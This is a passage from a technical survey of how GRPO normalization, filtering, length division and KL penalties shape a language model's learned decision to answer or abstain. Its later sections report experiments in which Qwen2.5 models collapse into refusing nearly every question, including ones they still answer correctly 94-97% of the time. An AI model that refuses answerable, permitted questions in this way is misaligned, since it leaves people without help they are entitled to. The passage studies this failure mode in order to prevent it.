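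- When p is well below 1/G, almost every group with any attempt has exactly one, and the average push per response is p(2q − 1)√(G − 1). It contains no λ, and it changes sign at q = 1/2. In effect, the penalty is 1 for every value the designer might have chosen.

For questions with q between 1/2 and the intended threshold, training pushes the model toward answering when attempts are rare and away from answering when they are common. The attempt rate settles in between, at a value that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/G and rises with q. The group size, which developers usually choose based on cost, therefore affects how often the model answers these questions. In small groups, the balance point can be high. In the example above, it is 72%, almost six times 1/G.

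Che and colleagues confirmed the formulas by listing every possible composition of a group. The push at low attempt rates matched (2q − 1)√(G − 1) to three decimals for λ of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also tested the formulas on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They froze Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained only a four-parameter add-on, which converts the model's relative preference for answering over refusing into a probability of answering. The rewards came from answers generated and graded beforehand, and the tests used groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. At low attempt rates, the push did not depend on λ. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 shifted the attempt rate at which the pattern changed by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

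Their experiments on whole models used RLOO, which has no division, so they do not show a fully trained model settling at the wrong threshold. The closest evidence comes from a different reward, a bonus for diverse answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated where the division should move a model trained with that bonus. Trained 9-billion-parameter models landed within 0.01 of the calculated values with groups of four and eight. This at least suggests that calculations over possible groups carry over to real training runs.

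The shift also depends on the mix of questions. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the shift for a logic task in which a model can either claim that a statement follows from some rules, for a guaranteed payoff b, or try to prove that it does not, for a payoff r if the proof is valid. The model's proofs were valid 77% of the time. With mean-only advantages, the update favors attempting a proof roughly when 0.77r exceeds b. Dividing by the spread of rewards moves this threshold to r = b. When r is only slightly larger than b, a group whose proofs are all valid has a tiny spread of rewards, so dividing by it pushes the model strongly toward attempting proofs. For this model, such groups outweighed all the others.

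Adding λ to every reward lets us apply this result to abstention. The certain payoff b becomes λ and the prize r becomes 1 + λ, which is larger for any λ. So for questions with the same mix of success rates, no penalty, however large, would make the average divided update favor abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train with the division, so this remains a prediction.

A penalty of 1 avoids most of this. When λ is 1, swapping right and wrong answers reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average push is zero at q = 1/2, the threshold the designer asked for, whatever the group size and attempt rate. Che and colleagues suggest this is one reason why TruthRL, which combines GRPO with a penalty of 1, has reduced hallucination without running into the problem. An experiment at λ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that dividing by the spread of rewards is safe at other penalties.

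Varying the reward for abstaining causes a related problem. *TIAR* (2026) considers a reward of 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining, where p̂ is an estimate of how often the model gets the question right. Changing this reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the correct and wrong answers. The shift in the mean is harmless on average because of the cancellation shown earlier, so any systematic distortion must come from the standard deviation. In the paper's test, accuracy fell by 0.76% and a combined score for abstaining in the right places rose by 0.15%, compared with a fixed ternary reward, but differences this small could be noise.

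### Discarding groups without a signal

DAPO's filter replaces groups whose responses all received the same reward with groups from other questions. This seems like a remedy for a model that abstains too much, because it discards groups made up only of abstentions. When the model attempts an answer 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions.

Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with no variation in reward doesn't change the average push per generated response. If one group in 125 has any variation, the filter makes each update about 125 times as large but needs about 125 times as many responses to fill the batch. Training therefore looks much faster when measured by the number of updates, but not when measured by the amount of text generated, which is what costs money.

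The filter cannot restore λ's effect either. At an attempt rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the groups of eight that contain any attempt contain exactly one, and in those groups the division cancels λ. Developers also cap how many extra groups the software may sample. On Che and colleagues' real questions, groups without variation used up that allowance from the first step, so the researchers could not test the filter there.

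The proof applies only to filters that discard groups with no signal. Dropping groups whose rewards vary a little, or favoring questions of medium difficulty, changes the average update. Adding artificial zero-reward responses to a group with identical rewards also creates a signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* analyzes this method for groups of all-correct answers. It would have no effect on a group of abstentions that already earn zero.

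### Stating the required confidence in the prompt

The cancellation matters most when λ is meant to vary between questions. Someone looking up a recipe may accept an answer the model is 50% sure of, while a doctor checking a dose may want 95%. A model could serve both if the user stated the required confidence in the prompt and the model abstained whenever q was below that level.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train such a model with explicit risk thresholding (ERT). For each training question, ERT drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1. The prompt stated t and the matching penalty in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and the reward applied that penalty. The trained model's refusal and hallucination rates stayed about the same whatever t it was given.

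The ERT researchers had blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once, and others had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. He and colleagues instead blamed division by the standard deviation, which ERT inherited from standard GRPO. When they reproduced ERT, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. Most of the remaining varied groups had two outcomes, and groups with a single outcome eventually dominated. In a two-outcome group, a wrong answer gets the same advantage at t = 0.1, where λ is 0.11, as at t = 0.9, where λ is 9. The prompts stated different thresholds, but in most groups the size of the penalty had no effect on the update.

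Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), drops the division and keeps the subtraction of the mean. This restores λ and exposes a problem that the division had been hiding. The penalty t/(1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99, and it has no upper limit. Since one set of parameters serves all thresholds, a few groups with a very high t can dominate an update. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they can set:

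- correct answer: (1 − t)^b
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t(1 − t)^(b−1)

The factor is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the answering threshold is still t. The factor does change the weight of one threshold relative to another.

| Target t | Correct / wrong at b = 0 | Correct / wrong at b = 0.5 | Correct / wrong at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 / −0.11 | +0.95 / −0.11 | +0.90 / −0.10 |
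| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.71 / −0.71 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.32 / −2.85 | +0.10 / −0.90 |

With b = 0, these are ERT's rewards. With b = 1, the penalty cannot exceed 1, but the incentive to abstain at high targets is much weaker. For a question with q = 0.7 and a target of 0.9, answering is worse than abstaining by 2 points at b = 0 but only 0.2 at b = 1. RLEC raises b linearly from 0 at the start of training to 1 by the last step, so the model gets strong incentives while it is learning to tell the targets apart and gentler updates later.

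He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half mathematics problems and half from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about several supplied paragraphs. In the version they used, some questions come without one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacks the evidence to answer. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. One prompt in ten had a target of 0, and the rest had targets drawn evenly between 0 and 0.9. They prompted the model to work through the problem and then either answer or write "I am not sure".

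Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. With ERT, TruthRL and ordinary binary-reward training, results on the same prompts barely changed as the target rose. On competition mathematics (AIME), He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01, with 1,024 samples for each. The abstention rate rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, above any target used in training. Wrong answers disappeared much faster than correct ones as the target rose, so the model was mostly withholding wrong answers.

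The model clearly responds to the target, but 81% is well short of 90%. Across all targets and test questions, accuracy fell below the target by an average of 0.013 with RLEC and 0.049 with binary training. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts, the shortfall was 0.381 with RLEC and 0.389 with binary training. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did no better there, with shortfalls of 0.368 and 0.372. The method can make a model act on its own sense of whether it is right, but that sense seems to be poor on these questions.

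The ablations, in which He and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, separate the causes better than the main result does:

- **Restoring the division.** With everything else the same, the abstention curves for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly overlapped again.
- **Larger groups with ERT.** Going from 8 to 16 responses did not help. On HotpotQA, groups with three outcomes still vanished quickly. On the mathematics problems more of them survived, yet the curves still largely overlapped.
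- **b fixed at 0.** The model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training.
- **b fixed at 0.5.** The curves separated only after about 400 steps, roughly two-thirds of the way through training.
- **b fixed at 1.** The curves nearly overlapped to the end, although there was no division.

The run with b = 1 shows that removing the division was necessary in this setup but not sufficient. Its rewards imply the right threshold for every target, and mean-only advantages preserve that threshold on average. The model still failed to learn it in the time available, presumably because the incentives were too weak. At b = 1, the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is 1 for every target, so groups that contain only right and wrong answers give the same update at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, and the model can learn what the target means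 only from groups that include abstentions.

The case for the gradual schedule is weaker than the case against the division. Holding b at 0.5 gave a smaller average shortfall from the target than the schedule did (0.008 against 0.013). He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it preserved more of the model's accuracy when the model had to answer. But pooled accuracy was 57.4% with the schedule and 57.2% with b fixed, and the largest gap was on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. They ran each setting once.

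### The case for keeping the division

However, the division also has advantages, which come from the same property. For a binary reward, Bay and Yearick prove that the update on a question is proportional to the group's standard deviation when GRPO divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation when it does not. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a question it gets right half the time. The easier question therefore gets an update more than five times as large without the division, but only about 2.3 times as large with it. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, GRPO with the division improved the success rate on the hardest questions, while GRPO without it stalled on them.

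Dividing by the spread of rewards helps a model learn to solve hard problems, but under a binary reward it is bad for abstention. On a single question, the push is always away from abstaining, and the division does not change that direction. It strengthens the push most where correct answers are rare, which is where a developer would most want the model to say "I don't know". When one response in eight is correct, the advantage of each abstention goes from −0.125 to −0.38, three times as large, while in an evenly split group it only doubles.

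Two other papers, as He and colleagues summarize them, argue that the division makes training more stable and faster. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* says that it automatically adjusts the step size for each question, which can make training converge better. *Learning to Correct*, by Ildiz and colleagues, reports that several variants of GRPO needed less data when they kept the division. The general idea is sensible, because a single learning rate is unlikely to suit both a question with rewards between 0 and 1 and a question with rewards between −9 and 1. The swings in RLEC's abstention rate at b = 0 are to be expected when nothing corrects for this difference.

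*GDPO* (2026) gives the most striking example of what can go wrong without dividing by the spread of rewards. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and for the correct format. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. Without it, none did, although accuracy was about the same (29.3%, against 30.2% with the division). Before training, 4.7% of outputs had the correct format. A plausible explanation is that a small component of the reward has too little effect on training when nothing rescales it. A small bonus for honest abstention, added to a larger reward for correctness, might have too little effect for the same reason.

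Dividing by the standard deviation seems to have little effect on accuracy when the reward is binary. He and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with such a reward, and it scored 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without. The division matters more when the size of the reward carries information, as it does with a penalty for wrong answers or a reward for stating an accurate probability. With the latter kind of reward, *AlphaBet* (2026) found that the division made a forecasting model's probabilities worse without significantly changing its accuracy. A developer who picks λ = 4.5 and then divides by the group's standard deviation may not get the threshold that λ was meant to set.

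A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean and then divide by one standard deviation calculated over the whole batch, which covers many questions. This scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so a wrong answer keeps its weight relative to a right one. In the ten groups from the start of this section, seven with a correct lone attempt and three with a wrong one, the standard deviation of all 80 mean-only advantages is 0.86. After dividing by it, each correct attempt gets +1.02 and each wrong one gets −4.57. The average over the ten attempts is −0.66, so the update favors abstaining, as it should when λ = 4.5.

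The factor still changes from one batch to the next. A batch with unusually many errors has a larger standard deviation and therefore gets a smaller update. This brings back a little of the original distortion, though far less when the batch holds hundreds of responses. Batch-wide scaling also still lets high targets dominate low ones when a batch contains both, so it would not replace RLEC's factor of (1 − t)^b.

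### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO also divides by response length, which bears on abstention. A response's advantage applies to each of its tokens. In the objective as Li and colleagues write it, GRPO averages over the tokens within each response before it averages over the group, so each token in a response of n tokens has a weight of 1/n. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduces Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and the one by the standard deviation.

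A bare "I don't know" takes perhaps ten tokens, and a worked answer may take 500. With equal advantages, each token of the abstention gets 50 times the weight. Since the choice between answering and abstaining often happens in the first few tokens, the length division could have a large effect on it. That effect can be derived from the formula, using the earlier model in which one number z controls the abstention rate a through the first token. Let an abstention have n₀ tokens and an attempt n₁. If the baseline is the average reward for that question, the average push toward abstaining from one response is

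a(1 − a)(r₀ − μ) · [(1 − a)/n₀ + a/n₁]

where r₀ is again the reward for abstaining and μ the expected reward of an attempt. The new factor in brackets is always positive. So short abstentions do not get an unfair advantage or disadvantage in direction, and the threshold stays put.

With n₀ = 10 and n₁ = 500, the factor is 0.095 when the model abstains 5% of the time and 0.007 when it abstains 95% of the time, so the same push changes the model about 14 times as fast in the first case. A model that rarely abstains therefore changes quickly when the reward favors abstaining, but if the reward later favors answering, a model that nearly always abstains returns to answering slowly. Under a binary reward, the same factor speeds up the loss of "I don't know" while abstentions are still a minority.

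The direction is safe only under two conditions. One is that the baseline matches the question. With a batch-wide baseline b, the average push is

a(1 − a)[(r₀ − b)/n₀ − (μ − b)/n₁]

and when abstentions are much shorter than attempts, the first term dominates. What counts then is whether abstaining pays more than the average response in the batch, and the model's chance of answering this particular question hardly matters. Recall the group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, in a batch whose mean reward was +0.2. Without the length division, the total push toward abstaining was +1. With it, the two abstentions contribute −0.03 and the six attempts +0.003, so the update discourages abstaining on a question the model gets wrong five times out of six.

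The other condition is that right and wrong attempts have similar lengths. If wrong attempts run longer, their penalty is spread over more tokens and counts for less. For example, with λ = 1 and q = 0.4, the model should abstain. If it does so half the time, the baseline is −0.1. In this example, abstentions and correct answers take 300 tokens, because the model reasons before deciding, and wrong answers take 600. Leaving out the common factors, abstentions contribute +0.10 toward abstaining, correct answers −0.44, and wrong answers +0.27, half of the 0.54 they would contribute at equal length. The total is −0.07, so training pushes the model toward answering.

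It is unclear how much these effects matter in practice, because the main experiments on abstention do not isolate them. Che and colleagues leave length normalization out of their analysis, and Bottman and Oblomkov avoid it by averaging over all the tokens in the batch. This averaging divides every response by the same number, so each token in a short abstention has the same weight as each token in a long answer, and neither the baseline nor the length of the wrong answers can move the threshold.

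## The KL penalty and the size of the reward

The KL penalty discourages the model from giving responses that the reference model would rarely give. If the reference model almost never says "I don't know", the penalty works against rewards that encourage abstention. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, the penalty's coefficient.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

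With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize, for each question x,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over the responses y that π generates. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the best π by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every response, which gives

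π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero.

For any two responses, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

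*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain why reinforcement learning often leaves a model with little variety in its responses. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The reward appears only as r/β. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Whether a β of 0.05 is strong or weak therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Early RLHF software, as Lambert describes it, adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL near a target, but most current implementations fix β in advance. With a fixed β, a designer who raises λ from 1 to 9 moves the answering threshold and also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

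### The decision to answer

Suppose that training can change how often the model attempts a question but not the quality of its answers, so q stays fixed. Let p be the probability of an attempt and p₀ the reference model's value of p. The KL term is then

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

An attempt has expected reward μ and an abstention has reward r₀, as before. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

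log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (μ − r₀)/β

The left side is the log-odds of answering. The optimum is the reference model's log-odds plus the expected gain from answering, divided by β.

Suppose a reference model answers 99% of the time, and consider a question with q = 0.4 and λ = 1. An attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. The reference model's log-odds of answering are log(99), or 4.60.

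| β | Expected gain / β | Log-odds of answering | How often the optimum answers | Value of q above which it usually answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | 3.60 | 97% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | −4 | 0.60 | 64% | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | −20 | −15.4 | 0.00002% | 0.48 |

The last column shows that the KL penalty moves the answering threshold. The optimum answers more often than not when

q > t − β · log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) / (c − w)

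where c − w is the difference between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer. With a β of 0.2, the designer asked for a threshold of 0.5 and would get 0.04. A reference model that answers half the time has log-odds of zero and causes no shift, while one that usually abstains shifts the threshold upward.

Two reward schemes with the same threshold can therefore also have different optima. The payoffs (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, −4) for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer both give a threshold of 0.8. For a question with q = 0.6, using β = 0.05 and the same reference model, the optimal policy answers 64% of the time under the first scheme and practically never under the second, because the second scheme's rewards are five times as far apart.

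He and colleagues' factor of (1 − t)^b would have a similar side effect with a KL penalty, though they trained without one. A factor of 0.1 (t = 0.9 and b = 1) would make β ten times as large relative to the rewards.

A designer could correct the shift by adding β · log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) to the reward for abstaining, which comes to 0.23 at β = 0.05 in the example. This would need an estimate of p₀ for each question. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same algebra in MARA, a method that raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, so that the optimum gives them as much probability as the common ones. In tests on language-model responses and molecule design, MARA increased variety without lowering quality.

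### When the model can learn the answer

The calculation changes if training can also shift probability from wrong answers to right ones. In the same example, the reference model's responses are 39.6% correct, 59.4% wrong and 1% abstentions. At β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies the correct share by e⁵ (about 148) and the wrong share by e⁻⁵, and leaves the abstention share unchanged. After the shares are rescaled to sum to 1, 99.98% of responses are correct. At smaller values of β, the correct share is even closer to 100%, including at β = 0.01, where the fixed-quality optimum almost never answers.

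Even if only one attempt in a thousand is correct at the start, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 answers correctly 90% of the time, abstains 6% and answers wrongly 4%. So on nearly any training question whose answer the model could learn, learning it scores higher under the objective than abstaining.

For isolated facts, that means memorizing them. Learning that one obscure treaty dates from 1871 mostly doesn't help the model date unrelated treaties, whereas learning a method of solving equations can help it with new problems. On an unseen factual question, q is about what it was before, and the fixed-quality formula gives the answering rate a designer would want the model to have learned.

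The optimum also does not reflect how long training takes to reach it. If a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts and abstains 1% of the time, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, while about 8% contain an abstention. Training will therefore reinforce abstention many times before it has a correct answer to reinforce.

With a binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward, so their ratio at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. In the example, that is 59 wrong answers for each abstention. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that changing β cannot alter the ratio between responses with equal rewards. A developer who uses a binary reward therefore can't tune β to make honest abstention more likely relative to error at the optimum.

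### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF usually puts the KL penalty in the reward. Lambert's sample code subtracts the KL penalty, scaled by β, from the reward at each token, then calculates advantages from the result. GRPO calculates advantages from the task reward alone, then adds the KL penalty to the loss. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes the GRPO objective this way, with the division by the group's standard deviation inside the advantage and the KL term outside it.

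The placement of the KL penalty affects which tokens it penalizes for a deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the full gradient, which includes an early token's effect on the KL penalties for the text that follows it. A penalty in the reward includes this effect. GRPO's loss omits it because it differentiates each token's penalty while treating the earlier tokens as fixed.

The early tokens often determine whether the model answers or abstains. Che and colleagues show that the full penalty lowers the optimal log-odds of answering by K_ans − K_abs, where K_ans measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and K_abs does the same for its refusals. The model can avoid the penalty on its changed answers by not answering. If K_ans is 2 and K_abs is 0, the 97% probability of answering in the table falls to 83%. The effect was tiny in their simulation,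 but the answers there barely changed.

*ARES* (2025) argues that including the KL penalty in the reward also raises the variance of the group's advantages, because the penalty differs between responses for reasons unrelated to the task.

When the KL term is in the loss, dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, because it rescales the reward but not the KL term. If the standard deviation is σ, maximizing r/σ − β · KL is equivalent to maximizing r − βσ · KL, so each question has its own effective β. The table gives the effective β for a nominal β of 0.05 when the model attempts the question every time.

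| q | λ | Standard deviation of rewards | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 2.69 | 0.135 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.20 | 0.060 |

At either penalty, the KL term is less than half as strong on the nearly hopeless question as on the moderately hard one. A larger λ widens the spread of rewards and strengthens the KL term by the same proportion, so the designer cannot overpower the KL term by enlarging all the rewards. (These values hold only while the model keeps attempting the question, because the standard deviation changes as the model starts to abstain.)

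If the KL penalty is in the reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the penalty and the task reward by the same number, which keeps their relative weight the same in most groups. The exception is a group whose responses all earned the same task reward, such as eight abstentions. Its rewards differ only in their KL penalties, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, just as it cancels λ in a group with two outcomes. Such a group pushes the model toward the reference as hard at β = 0.001 as at β = 0.1. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the same group has zero advantages and the KL term acts at its normal strength.

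DAPO's filter also weakens a KL term in the loss. Che and colleagues point out that the KL term acts only once per update, however many responses the model must generate to fill the batch. With groups of eight and an attempt rate of 0.1%, the filter reduces the KL term's pull toward the reference model by a factor of about 125 per generated response.

### Training without the penalty

That last effect rarely matters in practice, because DAPO as published has no KL term. Many developers of reasoning models also removed the term in 2025. Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples, and attributes the change to longer training runs, in which the penalty restricts exploration more, and to automatic checkers, which are harder to exploit than reward models.

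Without the penalty, the optimal policy answers whenever q exceeds t. The reference model then has no effect on the objective, but training still starts from it, so it still determines whether the model ever samples an abstention.

Dropping the penalty can also destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of a response. That experiment trained models from scratch, and its KL term measured distance from the model that generated the current batch. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of reusing a batch for several updates than about the effects of a penalty tied to a fixed reference model.

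A small β may not protect a model's earlier behavior much either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when two policies are compared at a small β, any advantage in average reward outweighs a difference in their distance from the original model. At β = 0.001, an extra 0.01 points of reward offsets 10 units of KL. The paper predicts qualitatively that a model unable to represent the optimum exactly will then concentrate on a few correct responses that it can produce reliably. This prediction is for binary rewards. If it extends to ternary rewards, a fixed refusal is an obvious candidate for the model to concentrate on, since it is short and never earns a penalty.

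### Why the penalty may not prevent total abstention

The KL penalty, which developers often rely on to keep a model from drifting too far, is small even when the model has drifted so far that it refuses every question. If the reference model answers 99% of the time, always abstaining gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046 points per question. In the example with q = 0.4 and λ = 1, the reference model loses 0.198 points per question by answering, so always abstaining scores better than the reference model whenever β is below about 0.043.

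Che and colleagues do the same calculation for a population of questions fitted to leaderboard data. Abstaining on every question is the best policy when β is below 0.139 if the reference model answers 80% of the time, and below 0.060 if it answers 99% of the time. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β.

Abstaining is right for questions that the model would probably get wrong. The danger is that it spreads to questions the model can answer and that training then can't undo it. Let v be the log-odds of answering a question and v₀ the reference model's value. The average push on v is

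p(1 − p) · [(μ − r₀) − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. When v falls below v₀, the second term becomes positive and pulls the model back toward answering. But the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms and approaches zero as the model stops answering, so the effects of the reward and the KL penalty both vanish.

When q = 0.95 and λ = 4.5, answering a question has an expected gain of 0.725, so the model should answer. With β = 0.01 and a reference answering rate of 99%, the push toward answering is about 0.19 if the model currently answers half the time. If it answers one time in 10,000, the push is about 0.00009, more than 2,000 times weaker, even though the terms in the brackets have grown slightly.

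If every question had its own log-odds, this question's answering rate would not have fallen so low, because its own push always favored answering. Real models share parameters across questions. Suppose 80% of the training questions have q = 0.25 and 20% have q = 0.95. An attempt loses 3.125 points on average on the first kind and gains 0.725 on the second. Weighted by frequency, the losses outweigh the gains by about 17 to 1, so any parameter that raises or lowers the answering rate on all questions moves toward abstention. By the time the model could learn to treat the two kinds differently, it attempts so few of either kind that it has almost nothing to learn from.

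Che and colleagues prove that this collapse to abstention requires three conditions, and that removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyze:

- Answering every question would lose points on average, which means that the average q is below t.
- The questions share an internal signal of confidence that has an upper and a lower limit.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, so that abstaining produces no information about whether an answer would have been right.

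Their simulations illustrate the first two. Half the questions had a q of 0.9 and half had a q of 0.2, and β was 0.001. At λ = 4.5, the best policy would have answered 3.5%, 25.9% or 46.9% of questions, depending on how well the confidence signal separated the two kinds, but the trained policy answered none in all three cases. At λ = 1, the average q of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.5, and the collapse did not occur. When the signal was unbounded, the policy eventually recovered completely.

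The KL penalty had little effect in the simulations. Lowering β from 0.001 to 0.0001 made about a 3% difference in how long the average reward took to reach zero. A bonus for randomness in the model's choices, another common way to prevent premature commitment, would not help either, because its gradient contains the same vanishing factor.

The collapse is also hard to see in the usual training logs. A model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward. As it abstains more, the average rises toward zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the reward curve looks like steady improvement.

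### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The estimated q was between 0.15 and 0.35 for about 80% of the questions and at least 0.90 for the other 20%. With λ = 4.5, the threshold was 0.82, so the model should have refused the first group and answered the second. The first token of each response had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering without sampling.

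The three runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the threshold shift to 1/2 that this division produces could not have caused the result. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000, it was no higher than 0.00002.

The model still knew the answers to these questions. When the researchers forced it to answer, sampling 256 responses per question, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. For more than 430 of the 500 questions in every run, they established with 95% confidence that accuracy was above the threshold at every checkpoint they tested.

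A control run used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty on all questions, but set the reward advantages on the low-accuracy questions to zero. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 in all three pairs of runs, so the pressure to abstain came from the low-accuracy questions and spread to the others through the shared parameters. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero on a fixed test batch, and the gradient from the KL penalty on the decision had a size below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

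A single run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went differently. This model was already cautious. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Within ten updates it still collapsed, while its control rose to 93%.

Second, it recovered after the median probability had stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. The median returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. The theory predicts this recovery, because the model slowly learns from its few remaining attempts to distinguish the two kinds of question, but the recovery time is extremely sensitive to the details. None of the smaller model's runs recovered within 8,000 updates.

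### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the model's own responses, so responses that the model has stopped giving barely count. The opposite version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, and it grows without limit as the model stops giving a response that the reference model gives often. (Che and colleagues call this second version "reverse", while Lambert uses that word for the first.)

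In the two-option case, the pull of KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the log-odds of answering is β(p₀ − p), without the factor p(1 − p). As the probability of answering falls to zero, the pull therefore approaches βp₀ instead of zero. With q = 0.4, λ = 1 and β = 0.01, the model would settle at answering about 5% of the time, compared with 0.00002% under the usual penalty. However, the same pull makes the model occasionally guess on questions it should always refuse. GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that this version of the penalty may not preserve variety when there are more than two possible responses.

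Che and colleagues write that RLHF does not use this direction. That is correct for a penalty in the reward, but GRPO's loss is a less clear case. For each sampled token, GRPO estimates the KL as

u − log u − 1

where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that the average of this estimate is the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). The software uses its gradient, however, not its value, and Liu, Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO for choosing the term as if the aim were to measure the KL accurately. Differentiating the estimate gives (1 − u) · ∇ log π. Averaged over the model's own samples, that is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the version that resists the collapse.

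In practice this may not help much. If the model answers once in 100,000 responses and the reference model answers 99% of the time, nearly all of the pull comes from that one response, for which u is about 99,000. The pull is negligible until the model samples that response, which then causes one enormous update. Calculating the KL from both models' full probabilities at the token where the model decides whether to answer would avoid the problem. Che and colleagues put the penalty in the reward in their language-model runs, so they did not test GRPO's version.

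### How far the result reaches

The experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues built the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model decided whether to answer or refuse in a single token, before any reasoning, and they did not test refusals in free text. Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and they ran the larger one only once. Their proofs also don't cover clipping, division by length, or models in which answers and refusals share all their parameters, as they do in the experiments.

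Bottman and Oblomkov's results on grade-school math suggest that the problem isn't confined to this setup. At the highest penalty, where answering everything lost points, their models also refused problems that the original model had always solved, which fits the first condition. But they too used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so evidence from other model families is still missing.

Other methods have trained abstention without a collapse. TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1, so answering everything loses points only if the average q is below 0.5, whereas at a penalty of 4.5 the threshold is 0.82. Che and colleagues add that curated questions, or questions supplied with relevant documents, probably keep the average above 0.5. The method from He and colleagues included low targets, at which answering was worthwhile even for a fairly uncertain model.

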